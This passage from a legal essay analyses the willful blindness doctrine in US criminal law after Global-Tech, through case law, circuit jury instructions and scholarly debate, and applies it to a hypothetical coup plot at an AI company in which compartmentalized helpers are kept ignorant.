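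Kennedy had argued that patent law exists to promote progress, so the idea of punishing equally blameworthy people alike has no force there. Alito, writing for the majority, replied directly in a footnote that he could not see why progress requires protecting people who encourage infringement and take deliberate steps to remain ignorant of it. Otherwise he relied on the doctrine's long history and its acceptance by every federal appeals court, with the possible exception of the D.C. Circuit. Kennedy answered that the Court does not usually settle important legal questions by counting lower courts.

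Kennedy thought the doctrine was unnecessary in any case. Jurors must usually infer knowledge from conduct, and he thought they might infer from the same facts that Pentalpha actually knew. The Ninth Circuit majority had dealt with a similar argument in *Jewell*. It said that many drug couriers can truthfully testify that they have no positive knowledge of what they carry, and that if the law required such knowledge, jurors could convict them only by misjudging honest testimony or ignoring the law. Kennedy answered in 2011 that knowledge does not require certainty, because the law often lets a judgment about probabilities count as knowledge. On that view, a helper who is almost sure about a plot may already know enough to be guilty without the willful blindness doctrine.

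### Why a patent ruling matters in criminal cases

*Global-Tech* was a civil lawsuit, and it strictly settles only what one section of the Patent Act requires. But the Court borrowed the doctrine from criminal law, and Alito drew its two requirements from appeals rulings in criminal cases. Kennedy warned that the majority appeared to be endorsing willful blindness for every federal crime that requires knowledge, without having heard from criminal defence lawyers. Law Journal Newsletters' *The New Willful Blindness Doctrine After Global-Tech* (2012) points out that the majority did not contest this. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* also describes the ruling as potentially covering all such crimes.

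The Supreme Court approved the willful blindness doctrine, which it had never squarely adopted before. This helps prosecutors, who can argue that a helper's deliberate ignorance satisfies the word "knowing" in the material support statute. The Court's definition also helps defendants because it excludes recklessness and requires deliberate action, which is stricter than what some lower courts had been telling jurors. Law Journal Newsletters expected that courts would have to revisit virtually all of their standard instructions on willful blindness, and federal courts were citing the decision in criminal cases before the end of 2011.

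## How have criminal courts applied the test since 2011?

Criminal courts soon adopted the *Global-Tech* test of belief and deliberate avoidance. Since then, they have argued mostly about the avoidance requirement, particularly whether a person who never asks has taken a deliberate action.

### What jurors hear

Most of the regional federal appeals courts, called circuits, have a model ostrich instruction that trial judges may adapt. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, has *Deliberate Ignorance* (instruction 4.9). The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, includes its instruction in *Defining the Crime and Related Matters*. For the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, the table gives the wording from a 2025 fraud trial, as reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Carrie Musselman* (2026).

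| Circuit | What the defendant must have believed | What the defendant must have done | When jurors may not find knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth | "aware of a high probability" of the fact | "deliberately avoided learning the truth" | The defendant actually believed the fact was false, or was simply negligent, careless or foolish |
| Sixth | "aware of a high probability" of the fact | "deliberately closed his eyes to what was obvious" | The defendant was only careless, negligent or foolish |
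| Seventh | "believed it was highly probable" | "took deliberate action to avoid learning that fact" | The defendant was merely mistaken or careless, or "failed to make an effort to discover the truth" |

The Seventh Circuit's wording is closest to the Supreme Court's, and it is the only one of the three that includes a statement to jurors that failing to investigate is not enough. None of the three includes a statement that recklessness is not enough, although Justice Alito designed the test to exclude recklessness.

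Suppose the engineer at the AI company thinks a plot is highly probable, makes the access change and asks no questions. Jurors in Chicago would have to acquit if the engineer only failed to ask, while jurors in San Francisco would have to decide for themselves whether not asking was deliberate avoidance. In San Francisco, though, the engineer would have an express defence if they actually believed the cover story despite the warning signs.

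The Ninth Circuit based its instruction on *Jewell*, the Tijuana marijuana case, which it reaffirmed in *United States v. Heredia* (2007). Carmen Heredia was driving a relative's car with marijuana in the trunk. She said she became suspicious only after passing the last exit before a Border Patrol checkpoint, when she could no longer safely stop and look. The court held that prosecutors need not prove that a defendant avoided the truth in order to have a defence later, so an engineer who avoids it only for fear of annoying the executive could still be willfully blind in the Ninth Circuit. The trial judge could have told jurors that Heredia did not act deliberately if she failed to investigate because of safety concerns, but had no duty to do so because she had not asked.

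In its commentary, the Sixth Circuit maintains that its instruction already meets both requirements of *Global-Tech*, and the Supreme Court counted the Sixth Circuit among the courts whose standard did. The claim is stronger for the belief requirement than for the requirement of deliberate action to avoid learning the fact, because a person can close their eyes to the obvious by carrying on with their work, which is hard to distinguish from the indifference that the Supreme Court said was not enough.

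The Sixth Circuit limits the doctrine in conspiracy cases. Prosecutors can use deliberate ignorance to prove that a defendant knew a conspiracy's purpose, but not that the defendant meant to join it. If the manager leased computers while avoiding the truth about the takeover, prosecutors would still need separate evidence that the manager had agreed to take part.

### The bus operator who did not ask

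In *United States v. Roberto Macias* (2015), Judge Richard Posner applied the avoidance requirement strictly. Macias had belonged to a ring that smuggled migrants across the Mexican border. After he was convicted for this, he moved back to Mexico and started a bus company for legal immigrants. In 2007 a member of La Familia Michoacana, a drug cartel, offered him generous pay to help move money from the United States to Mexico. Macias testified that the recruiter told him the money came from smuggling people. He said he had assumed as much and never asked.

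A jury convicted Macias of conspiring to distribute at least five kilograms of cocaine and of running an unlicensed money-transmitting business. He received 300 months in prison for the conspiracy and a concurrent 60 months for the other offence. He appealed only against the conspiracy conviction, mainly challenging the ostrich instruction.

If Macias was telling the truth, the cover purpose he believed in was itself criminal, like that of the manager who thinks the leased computers are for tax evasion. Posner wrote that a "total dupe is not a conspirator," so on that account Macias would be innocent of the drug conspiracy, just as a person who helps a stranger carry a box across the street is innocent if it turns out to contain cocaine.

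The prosecution had some evidence that Macias knew more, because a federal agent testified that the sums he handled were far larger than those in migrant smuggling. But Posner saw only two possibilities. If Macias had inferred from the amounts that he was working for drug traffickers, he knew the truth and the ostrich instruction was unnecessary. If he had instead inferred that he was working for an unusually large migrant-smuggling gang, he was innocent, because the instruction imposed no duty to find out. He had done nothing in either case to stop himself from learning more. Posner thought it more likely that the cartel would never have told him, since he had no need to know.

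The government argued that a person could avoid the truth purely psychologically, by shutting down their mind to it. Posner did not see how that applied to Macias. He held that a judge should not give an ostrich instruction without evidence of behaviour that jurors could reasonably see as an attempt to avoid confirming a suspicion. Telling a cartel member "I don't want to know" would count. The court reversed the conspiracy conviction and ordered a new trial because jurors might have convicted Macias merely for lacking curiosity.

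Macias's other conviction stood, and Posner was puzzled that prosecutors had not charged him with money laundering, which he thought they could easily have proved. That offence carries up to 20 years in prison and requires a defendant to know that the money comes from some kind of felony, though not which kind. Macias's story about migrant smuggling would have been close to a confession to it. A cover story that involves a crime gives a helper little protection if prosecutors can charge an offence that fits the story.

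### What *Macias* took from *Giovannetti*

Posner had drawn the same distinction 25 years earlier in *United States v. Giovannetti* (1990). A man named Janis had rented out a house that became a wireroom, a place where bookmakers take bets. The house was a short way down a side street from his route to work, so he could easily have gone past to see what his tenants were doing, but he never did. Posner wrote that Janis "failed to display curiosity" but did nothing to prevent the truth from reaching him. It would have been active avoidance if the house had stood on his usual route and he had changed that route for fear of what he might see.

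*Giovannetti* contrasted Janis with the defendant in *United States v. Diaz* (1988), a drug trafficker who sometimes stayed away from deliveries and sometimes pretended to be busy under the hood of his car. *Macias* applied this distinction between failing to look and taking steps not to see, which was by then also supported by *Global-Tech*'s requirement of "deliberate actions".

But *Giovannetti* was also a source of the government's theory of psychological avoidance. In that opinion, Posner had written that a person could avoid the truth by cutting off normal curiosity "by an effort of will". In *Macias* he called the phrase "judge playing psychologist" and admitted that he was one of the judges who had used it. He kept a narrower exception for cases in which failing to ask is "a ducking of responsibility, a violation of duty". Macias had no such duty, because his job was to move the money,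 which didn't require knowing where it came from.

### People who ought to ask

The Seventh Circuit has since made considerable use of that exception. In 2019 it upheld an ostrich instruction against Tantchev, who had exported shipping containers with stolen cars inside and said he never looked in them. According to Justia's summary, *United States v. Chogsom* (2019), jurors could conclude that he had purposely given these containers less scrutiny than he gave the other part of his business. He had departed from his own habits, though he had not gone out of his way to avoid the containers. Jurors might draw the same conclusion about an engineer who normally questions every request for access but lets one through unquestioned.

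The instruction in the table comes from the trial of Carrie Musselman, a chiropractor who owned a medical practice in Illinois. Among other things, the practice billed Medicare for a pain-relief device as though a surgeon had implanted it. In fact, staff stuck it to the patient's ear in five to ten minutes, and it fell off about a week later. Medicare paid an average of $6,500 for each device, which cost the practice $500 or less. Six employees separately told Musselman they were worried about the billing code.

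Unlike Macias, Musselman made enquiries. She contacted the manufacturer, who referred her to a consultant working for his company, and the consultant told her that the code was correct. She had already received warnings not to trust sellers on this subject. A jury convicted her of fraud, and the judge sentenced her to 20 months. On appeal, she argued that a person who makes enquiries is not willfully blind.

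The Seventh Circuit rejected the argument on August 27, 2026. Judge Maldonado wrote that defendants cannot protect themselves by taking steps that are "obviously not going to produce real answers". Musselman could have asked Medicare or an independent billing expert. As the owner, with her business and career at stake, she had a heightened obligation to investigate. The evidence of psychological avoidance was enough, so the court did not need to find physical avoidance.

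*Maldonado* did not require defendants to "leave no stone unturned", and cited an earlier ruling in favour of a man who bought a gun without asking a lawyer whether he was allowed to. *Macias* therefore still protects some people who fail to ask, but mostly those with little responsibility. A contractor who installs servers for the AI company could probably rely on *Macias*, but the company's head of security probably could not, because that job includes questioning odd changes to the approval list. Asking only the executive would not reduce the head of security's legal risk by much.

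### Thirty-two seconds

Ten days before *Musselman*, the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, had found avoidance on weaker evidence. In *United States of America v. Barrett Purvis* (2026), it upheld the conviction of a man who ran a marketing business for car dealerships. Purvis had obtained a $499,900 pandemic relief loan from the Small Business Administration and had agreed to use it only as working capital. He spent nearly $250,000 of it to repay a casino gambling debt and more than $90,000 on his own and his girlfriend's debts and expenses.

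Purvis said he had not known about the restriction. He called himself a "dinosaur when it comes to computers". A former colleague had completed the application for him with information he supplied. He testified that he looked over parts of the agreement and then "would just sign, sign, sign". An electronic record showed he finished signing 32 seconds after opening the document.

The court found that Purvis's later statements to a tax investigator were evidence of a guilty belief. He first said he had spent the money on gift cards, travel and meals. Under questioning he admitted to $60,000 of gambling debts, then to a payment of $112,000, and finally to about $235,000. The court also found evidence of avoidance in how quickly he signed and how he relied on the colleague, which jurors could see as the behaviour of a "hands-off manager" who did not want to know the terms.

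The evidence of avoidance seems weak. Many people sign standard terms without reading them, and impatience or trust would explain the 32 seconds at least as well as a plan to stay ignorant. The changing answers suggest that Purvis had something to hide by the time the investigator called, but they reveal little about what he suspected when he signed. In the Seventh Circuit he might have argued that he had merely lacked curiosity, as Janis and Macias had.

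One important difference is that Purvis had the terms on his screen and promised to obey them, whereas nobody gave Macias a document describing the source of the cash. A borrower who signs a promise arguably has a duty to read it, which would bring Purvis close to the exception in *Macias*. If the manager at the AI company signed a stack of leases without reading them, and one specified what the computers were for, the manager's case would look more like Purvis's.

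The instruction at Purvis's trial is also hard to reconcile with *Global-Tech*. Jurors could find that he knew of the fraud if he "had every reason to know but deliberately closed his eyes", which is an objective standard, whereas the Supreme Court's is subjective. The opinion does not cite *Global-Tech* and relies on the Eleventh Circuit's own formula, under which the defendant must have contrived to avoid the facts "in order to have a defense" if prosecuted. The Ninth Circuit does not require that motive, so the Eleventh Circuit's standard is stricter in that respect, even though the court applied it generously to the prosecution. The opinion is unpublished and does not bind later panels of judges.

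### Several instructions at once

A Maryland case raised the separate question of what happens when jurors hear about willful blindness along with other rules that make guilt easier to prove. Wilson Tita, Eric Nji and Wilson Fonguh belonged to a group of Cameroonian Americans who secretly sent weapons to English-speaking fighters in Cameroon. They called it the Peanut Project, after their code word for bullets, and worked in a member's basement. In 2019 federal agents searched a shipping container and found 39 firearms and more than 35,000 rounds of ammunition, much of it hidden inside compressor tanks. Someone had ground the serial numbers off 28 of the guns.

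A jury convicted the three men of conspiracy, smuggling and transporting firearms with obliterated serial numbers, and each was sentenced to 63 months in prison. They denied knowing about the serial numbers, but in November 2025 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found ample evidence that they knew. Another member testified that he had ground off the numbers with a noisy machine in a space about three metres square while Nji and Fonguh were in the basement.

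The court also upheld the ostrich instruction. It reasoned that if jurors believed the men had only loaded packages that others had already wrapped, they could infer that the men had deliberately chosen not to handle the guns. This reasoning goes well beyond *Giovannetti* because it treats a lack of contact with the evidence as a sign of avoidance. The inference is plausible for committed members of a small group who could have done any of the jobs in the room. It would be much weaker against a helper in a compartmentalized plan whose leader had decided that the helper would see only wrapped packages.

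Seddiq, Trodden and Wagner (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. They pointed out that nobody had shown that the men avoided the basement or the area where the grinding took place, but they mainly objected to the combination of jury instructions. Besides willful blindness, the judge had explained accomplice liability and the *Pinkerton* rule, which makes conspirators liable for one another's foreseeable crimes, and had told jurors that knowledge was "a matter of inference". They argued that together these instructions allowed a conviction without proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and that the Fourth Circuit had never considered their joint effect.

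They had a point about *Pinkerton*, because a juror who finds it merely foreseeable that someone would grind off the numbers can convict under that rule without deciding what the defendant knew or avoided learning. But *Pinkerton* applies only to people who have already joined a conspiracy, so combining it with willful blindness puts a helper who knowingly agreed to part of a plan at much greater risk than one who agreed to nothing unlawful.

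On February 26, 2026, the Solicitor General waived the government's right to respond to the petition unless the Court requested a response (Sauer, 2026, *Waiver*). The Court rarely takes a case without requesting one, so the petition was unlikely to be granted. Its outcome is unconfirmed. The Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for April 6 shows that the Court denied the petition with the next docket number, but it does not mention this one.

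### Have the courts diluted the test?

The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) complains that federal appeals courts have been reluctant to apply the stricter standard of *Global-Tech* in criminal cases. In its view, prosecutors usually ask for a willful blindness (or "ostrich") instruction when their evidence of knowledge is weak, give the defence no advance warning, and invite jurors to convict people who were only negligent or reckless.

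Prosecutors answer that they cannot know in advance which evidence jurors will believe. The Ninth Circuit accepts this argument and lets them argue both actual knowledge and willful blindness in the same trial, even though a defendant cannot have been in both states of mind. Jurors might reject a witness who claims to have told the defendant everything, yet believe others who describe the defendant refusing to listen. Courts also worry about letting careful criminals escape. The Fourth Circuit has written that it would be unjust to let "the most clever, inventive, and sophisticated wrongdoers" protect themselves by always trying to avoid knowledge.

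The defence lawyers' complaint is only partly right about the wording of instructions. The Seventh Circuit used to require a "strong suspicion", as in Macias's trial, but its jury instructions now closely follow the Supreme Court's language. The complaint is more convincing about what judges accept as evidence of avoidance. The decisive evidence in *Purvis* was a hurried signature, and the Fourth Circuit relied on the possibility that the men had not touched the guns. Appeals courts also tend to defer to the trial judge. Musselman's judge called the instruction "a close call", and the Seventh Circuit treated that as a sign of careful judgment.

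Courts also differ on what to do when a judge gives the instruction wrongly. The Sixth Circuit treats the error as harmless if the prosecution presented sufficient evidence of actual knowledge, because it assumes that jurors followed the instruction and did not convict on a theory that lacked evidence. In *Macias*, Posner thought the evidence of knowledge was sufficient but not overwhelming, and ordered a new trial. Under the Sixth Circuit's rule, Macias would probably have lost his appeal and served his 25-year sentence.

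### Why *Cox v. Sony* does not change this

In March 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed a related area of civil law in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, where record companies had sued an internet provider over its customers' piracy. It held that a provider is liable only if it intends customers to use its service for infringement, which the copyright owner can prove by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. Continuing to serve customers it knows are infringing is not enough. On April 6 the Court vacated a ruling against another provider, Grande Communications, and told the lower court to reconsider it in light of *Cox*. Willful blindness substitutes for knowledge, which is no longer enough, so it is now much less useful to copyright owners in such lawsuits. But prosecutors can still use the doctrine, because *Cox* concerned civil liability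 for other people's copyright infringement and did not change the mental states that criminal statutes require.

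## Does the doctrine reach helpers whom someone else keeps in the dark?

Most willful blindness cases involve people who kept themselves ignorant, but in a compartmentalized plot the leader keeps the helpers ignorant. To see how much that matters, suppose the executive's plot at the AI company included kidnapping members of Congress. Prosecutors charge the engineer who changed the list of approvers with material support, and try to prove that the engineer knew the change would help with the kidnapping. The table gives the likely result for five versions of the engineer, assuming jurors correctly infer what the engineer thought.

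| What the engineer thought and did | Belief requirement | Avoidance requirement | Likely result | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected nothing | Not met | Not met | Not guilty | Almost certain |
| Had a mild suspicion and asked nothing | Not met | Probably not met | Not guilty | Fairly sure |
| Had a strong suspicion and asked nothing | Met | Disputed | Could go either way | Depends on the court and the engineer's duties |
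| Had a strong suspicion and asked not to be told | Met | Met | Guilty | Fairly sure |
| Believed the task served a lesser wrong | Not met for the plot | Makes no difference | Not guilty of helping the plot, perhaps guilty of the lesser crime | Fairly sure about the plot |

### From no suspicion to a strong one

An engineer who noticed nothing odd is innocent, even if any sensible colleague would have wondered why both new approvers were close to the executive. But jurors may not believe that the engineer noticed nothing, especially if the warning signs were obvious.

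Now suppose the engineer noticed the list and thought there was a one in ten chance that it served a violent plot. Courts almost never tell jurors what "high probability" means. Simons is nearly certain that the drafters of the Model Penal Code, who used the same phrase, meant more than 50 percent. One in ten is far below that, so the engineer was at most reckless. Jurors may not apply this distinction, however. In experiments Simons describes, ordinary people could not reliably tell knowing conduct from reckless conduct. A 2018 study found that they also tended to think recklessness deserved punishment in situations where the law usually requires knowledge.

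Some writers think the threshold is a mistake. Husak and Callender's 1994 paper *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis* imagines a foreigner who offers either of two American tourists $100 to carry a suitcase home. When they ask what is in it, he replies, "You have no need to know." They refuse. He then offers each of them $100 to carry one of two suitcases, and promises that one is empty. They accept. Each tourist now thinks the chance of carrying something illegal is no more than one in two, but anyone who would have convicted a tourist for accepting the first offer would probably convict for accepting the second. With three tourists and two empty suitcases, each would think his own was probably empty.

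Husak and Callender conclude that a well-founded suspicion is enough if the person could easily have checked and chose not to in order to keep a defence. Their test differs from the federal one, but the mildly suspicious engineer would not necessarily be guilty under it either, because an engineer who was simply too busy or incurious to check had no such motive.

An engineer who put the chance of a plot at 70 percent probably meets the belief requirement. At 99 percent, jurors could find that the engineer knew. If the engineer made the change and asked nothing, the case depends on whether silence counts as a deliberate action. Simons reads *Global-Tech* as apparently requiring an affirmative step, and under *Macias*, a mere lack of curiosity is not enough. But in *United States v. Lange* (2016), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, said that a situation may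 be "so overwhelmingly suspicious" that failing to question it establishes avoidance. An engineer who stays silent therefore faces more legal risk in New York than in Chicago, where *Macias* applies.

Even in Chicago, the engineer might be convicted if the job included checking access requests, because the Seventh Circuit can treat a failure to ask as avoidance when the person had a duty to ask. Without such a duty, it is hard to prove why someone stayed silent. The same court acknowledged in *United States v. Carrillo* (2006) that there is generally no way to look into a defendant's mind and see whether they pushed away an uncomfortable thought.

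The engineer may also have had a good reason to keep quiet. Simons writes that, in principle, a person who could not have found out, or who justifiably feared for their safety, is reckless but not willfully blind. He notes that the bare wording of *Global-Tech* contains no such exception. A helper who feared the plotters could therefore rely on one only if the judge read it into the decision.

### Asking not to be told

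Suppose the executive begins to explain the new list, and the engineer, who still puts the chance of a plot at 70 percent, says "I'd rather not know." Saying this is a deliberate action to avoid learning the truth. Mosley and Wise (2008) cite a 1990 ruling by the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, that behaviour amounting to "don't tell me, I don't want to know" shows deliberate ignorance.

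A joke can be enough to justify instructing a jury on willful blindness. In *United States v. Goffer* (2013), a securities fraud case that Simons discusses, a trader named Goffer told a potential recruit that he was "better off not knowing" where the stock tips came from, in case the government ever asked. Goffer had said that his source was a construction worker, and Kimelman, another defendant, added that the source was a guy fixing a pothole down the street. The Second Circuit held that Kimelman's remark showed his own conscious avoidance and that the jury was entitled to hear this "ostrich" instruction.

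A helper can start as an innocent dupe and become willfully blind later. *Contrived ignorance* (Luban, 2007) describes two businessmen who borrowed hundreds of millions of dollars using forged leases as security. The law firm that handled the loans suspected nothing. After nearly ten years, the businessmen's accountant discovered the fraud and wrote the firm a detailed warning. The accountant's lawyer tried to deliver it by hand, but the firm's lead partner did not want to see it and asked the accountant to take it back. The two businessmen provided more than half of the firm's annual billings. For most of the decade, the partner seems to have resembled the attorney in *Global-Tech*, whose client had not told him about the copied fryer, but once he refused the letter, he was helping to keep himself ignorant.

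The hardest part of prosecuting the engineer who refused an explanation is proving what the engineer suspected. "I'd rather not know" shows that the engineer didn't want to hear about something, but that might have been an office feud or a merger. The prosecutor needs other evidence that the engineer thought a violent plot was highly probable.

### Believing in a lesser wrong

In the last version, the engineer thinks the new list is meant to hide safety failures from a regulator. As in *Macias*, sincerely believing that the crime is a different one is a defence to the graver charge. The engineer might still be guilty of helping to deceive the regulator, if the company was deceiving one.

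The false belief also gives the helper another explanation for the warning signs. An engineer who is 80 percent sure that the secrecy is meant to hide a regulatory fraud cannot also think it 70 percent likely that it is meant to hide a coup plot, unless the engineer thinks the executive may be doing both. A criminal cover purpose can therefore keep suspicion of the plot too weak to meet the belief requirement, even when the same warning signs would otherwise have been enough. An engineer in this position who says "I'd rather not know" is avoiding the details of the fraud and is still not willfully blind to the plot.

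A vaguer belief is harder to classify. Husak and Callender mention *United States v. Batencort* (1979), in which a stranger paid a man to carry a suitcase from Colombia to Texas. The man admitted knowing it contained "something illegal" but did not investigate what. A courier on that route can make an obvious guess, but an engineer who thinks only that the executive is up to something illegal has many more possibilities to consider, most of them very different from a seizure of power.

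### Why the leader's secrecy usually protects the helper

The avoidance requirement concerns what the defendant did to stay ignorant. When the executive splits up the work, keeps the engineer out of meetings and makes up a reason for the new list, the engineer can remain ignorant without doing anything to avoid the truth.

Writers who want a broader doctrine than *Global-Tech* also hesitate to blame people who had no way to find out. Husak and Callender require that the person failed to use "reliable, quick, and ordinary" means of learning the truth. Sarch's *Criminally Ignorant* (2019) similarly requires a deliberate failure to take reasonably available steps. A courier can open a suitcase, but the engineer has nothing comparable to inspect, and the obvious person to ask is the executive, who would repeat the cover purpose.

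That does not excuse every helper who asked no questions. Husak and Callender point out that a courier without a key to the suitcase could still have questioned the person who handed it over. An evasive answer can also be informative. If the executive could not explain why the request had skipped the usual review, the engineer would have learned something important without hearing about the plot.

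In Sarch's main example, the chief executive of a car company suspects that middle managers are faking emissions tests. When his advisers offer to investigate, he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters and never to mention the subject again. He has the power to find out and uses it to stay ignorant. A junior helper in a compartmentalized plan rarely has that power. The doctrine is a greater threat to people between the leader and the junior helpers, such as a manager who thinks a takeover is likely and orders staff to leave certain details out of their reports.

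### Need-to-know rules, extra pay and transfers

A helper may cooperate with the leader's secrecy without saying "don't tell me". Husak and Callender call the tourists' acceptance of the original suitcase offer a "paradigm case" of willful blindness, which suggests that accepting a need-to-know rule could also qualify. Posner drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *Macias*, where he counted it in the cartel helper's favour that the helper had no need to know. The difference lies partly in what the helpers had reason to suspect. When a stranger offers money to carry a sealed suitcase across a border and refuses to say what it contains, there are few innocent explanations.

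For an employee, it matters when the secrecy rule began and how widely it applies. An engineer who accepted the company's ordinary secrecy rules on joining, years before the plot, did not do so to avoid learning about it. The result could differ if the engineer became suspicious of one task and then agreed to a special rule against discussing it, particularly if the company's own security staff were also kept out. Hellman (2009), in *Willfully Blind for Good Reason*, argues that choosing to remain ignorant is culpable only when the choice is unjustified. By that standard, a rule that protects trade secrets or classified work is a good reason not to ask, but not once the engineer thinks the rule is probably hiding a violent crime.

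Extra pay is better evidence of belief than of avoidance. If the executive pays the engineer a year's salary for an hour's work, jurors may infer that the engineer realised the work was not routine. Payment for silence alone does not meet the avoidance requirement, because an engineer who promises to tell nobody else can still ask questions. Payment for not asking questions comes much closer, because the engineer has agreed to stay ignorant. A prosecutor would not need a written agreement to prove this. A U.S. Court of International Trade opinion quotes a 1994 criminal ruling that requires only evidence from which a jury could infer deliberate avoidance.

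If the engineer asks to leave a project because the meetings have become awkward, but keeps working on the access list from another team, the engineer resembles the landlord in Posner's example, who changes his route to work for fear of what he might see. If the executive orders the transfer instead, the engineer is only following instructions.

The hardest case is an engineer who accepts a transfer because the job is better, knowing that it will also mean hearing less. The engineer knows the move will preserve their ignorance, but that is not why they accept it. Simons finds that courts uniformly require people to have stayed ignorant on purpose. Sarch agrees that most do, but thinks some have suggested that staying ignorant knowingly is enough, and he prefers that broader rule. A few courts apply the doctrine more narrowly. According to Simons, the Eleventh Circuit requires a motive to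 escape liability, and the First Circuit appears to as well. An engineer who simply wanted the better job would not have that motive.

### The leader's dilemma

A leader has to give helpers a cover purpose for their work. If it is convincing, they suspect nothing and are innocent, so the law can neither deter nor punish them. If it is unconvincing, some of them will come to think that a crime is highly probable. They then meet the doctrine's belief requirement, and any step they take to avoid learning the truth could make them guilty.

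This puts some pressure on a leader, because a helper who becomes suspicious may now fear prison and refuse, demand an explanation or warn someone. If the leader answers honestly, the helper knows about the plan and faces the full threat of punishment, while an unconvincing lie makes the helper more suspicious.

But suspicion alone is not enough for a conviction, which weakens the dilemma. A helper who has partly seen through a thin cover story can keep working and say nothing, and some courts will probably acquit him. The helper in the opening example expected to gain 4.5 from a plot with a 90 percent chance of success, and to lose 10 if failure always led to punishment. If silence halves the chance of conviction after a failure, the expected loss falls to 5, only slightly more than the expected gain from the promotion. The avoidance requirement was meant to protect people who are merely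 reckless, but it also makes the law less of a deterrent to the people a leader most needs to keep working.

The rule also gives worried helpers an incentive to stay silent, because saying "don't tell me" creates evidence of guilt and merely thinking it may not. The law would do more to stop a plot if employees had a stronger reason to ask questions. How often they ask in practice depends on much more than the law.

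### Is blindness as bad as knowledge?

Courts usually justify the doctrine by the equal culpability thesis, the claim that a willfully blind person is as blameworthy as one who knew. But willful blindness and knowledge are different states of mind. Husak and Callender imagine Smith, who believes a gem he has found is a diamond but has no jeweller to ask. Jones has the same evidence about his own gem, and he also has a ruby, which only a diamond will scratch. He doesn't test the gem on the ruby because he would rather not know. Jones may be more blameworthy than Smith, but he knows no more than Smith.

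Yaffe (2018) defends the thesis with a simple formal model. On his view, knowledge matters because acting with it shows how little weight a person gives to other people's interests, and a person who did not inquire shows exactly the same disregard. Simons mentions another argument, that the willfully blind person would most likely have gone ahead even with full knowledge.

That argument is weakest for the helpers in a compartmentalized plan. A leader who hides a coup from the engineer probably does so because the engineer might refuse to help. Even an engineer who says "I'd rather not know" may be avoiding the truth because they couldn't continue if they heard it. This is hardly admirable, but it is different from being willing to help overthrow the government.

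Husak and Callender doubt that any general answer is possible. Some willfully blind defendants may be as culpable as those who know, some less, and a few perhaps more. They suspect that many are less culpable, because usually only people with small parts in a crime can stay ignorant of it. They cite Paul Robinson's proposal to punish ordinary participants half or two-thirds as severely as the organisers. This reasoning fits a divided plot well, since the leader deliberately gives each helper a small part. But a small part can be indispensable, and if the plotters could not have used the model without the engineer's change, the size of the task is a poor measure of the harm it did.

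Critics also object that equal blame would not be enough for a conviction. Many people think an attempted murderer whose bullet misses is as bad as a murderer, but no court may convict him of murder while the statute requires a death. By the same reasoning, a court should not convict someone who lacked knowledge under a statute that requires it. The principle of legality forbids judges to punish conduct merely because it resembles a crime. Kennedy made the same objection in *Jewell* and *Global-Tech*. The objection is a strong argument against judges extending a statute, but Congress could answer it by writing willful blindness into the law.

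Lawyers are an awkward case for the thesis because their profession sometimes requires them not to know. Luban (1999), in *Contrived Ignorance*, observes that criminal defence lawyers rarely ask clients whether they did it. Instead, they ask what evidence the police might have, frame their questions narrowly and cut off a client who seems too eager to confess. They do this to preserve deniability, the motive that Husak and Callender treat as the mark of willful ignorance. Hellman argues that such lawyers are justified, as are doctors who don't investigate whether a patient is telling them the truth. The lawyer at the AI company could not easily rely on this argument, because a lawyer who writes a memo on emergency powers may be helping with a future crime, whereas a defence lawyer represents someone the state is accusing of a past one.

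Sarch defends a narrower version of the thesis. He compares two people who commit the same act in the same circumstances, one knowingly and one in willful ignorance, and thinks they are equally culpable in some cases but not all. *Knowledge by Any Other Name*, a critical review, explains that Sarch combines the blame for two separate wrongs. The willfully ignorant person must first have foreseen the risk, known that they could investigate without undue harm, and breached a duty to inform themselves. They must then have gone ahead recklessly.

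On this account, an engineer who strongly suspected a plot and could have asked the security team but did not may be as culpable as one who knew, unless asking would have been dangerous. Sarch would go further than current law by letting repeated, reckless failures to find out substitute for knowledge in egregious cases. That might cover an engineer who let strange requests go by for months. But he does not think culpable ignorance can ever substitute for purpose, so the engineer might be punished for knowingly helping a coup but not for intending one.

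Simons accepts the thesis in principle but objects to how courts use it. After researching hundreds of recent cases, he concluded that judges should suspend the doctrine until research shows that jurors can apply it accurately and consistently, or at least narrow it considerably. If judges keep it, he suggests requiring a highly culpable reason for not investigating. He concedes that without the doctrine, courts might quietly stretch the meaning of "knowledge".

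Sarch's version seems the most defensible for helpers whom someone else keeps ignorant, because it depends on whether the helper had a real opportunity to learn the truth, which compartmentalization takes away. But it is complicated, and jurors who cannot reliably tell knowledge from recklessness may struggle to assess two wrongs committed at different times, as it requires.

### Should the law punish reckless helpers?

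Robbins (1990), in *The Ostrich Instruction*, objects that judges who substitute a lesser mental state for knowledge take over the legislature's job of defining crimes. Robbins would instead have legislatures add recklessness as a basis for conviction for particular crimes.

Under a recklessness standard, the engineer who thought a plot 70 percent likely and asked no questions would probably be guilty. The prosecutor would no longer have to prove deliberate avoidance, so the leader's secrecy would no longer protect the engineer. An engineer who put the chance at one in ten might also be guilty, since whether a risk is substantial depends partly on how bad the outcome would be. A one in ten chance of helping to kidnap members of Congress is much harder to justify than the same chance of helping someone evade a parking fine.

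Husak and Callender object that such a rule would catch ordinary people. Their example is someone who imports legal goods from a country that produces drugs. The importer knows that someone might have hidden drugs in a shipment, so a law against reckless possession would pressure importers to search everything. People who manage computer access or lease out servers could face similar pressure, because they regularly handle requests they don't fully understand.

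Simons replies that the Code's requirement of a gross departure from law-abiding conduct significantly limits who counts as reckless. He adds that reckless offenders should receive lighter sentences than knowing ones. Few employees who receive an odd request for access will consciously think of a coup, so most would not be reckless. They face a greater danger after a plot has failed, when everyone knows what the access list was for and jurors may find it hard to believe that the engineer did not see it at the time.

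### Should the law require helpers to ask?

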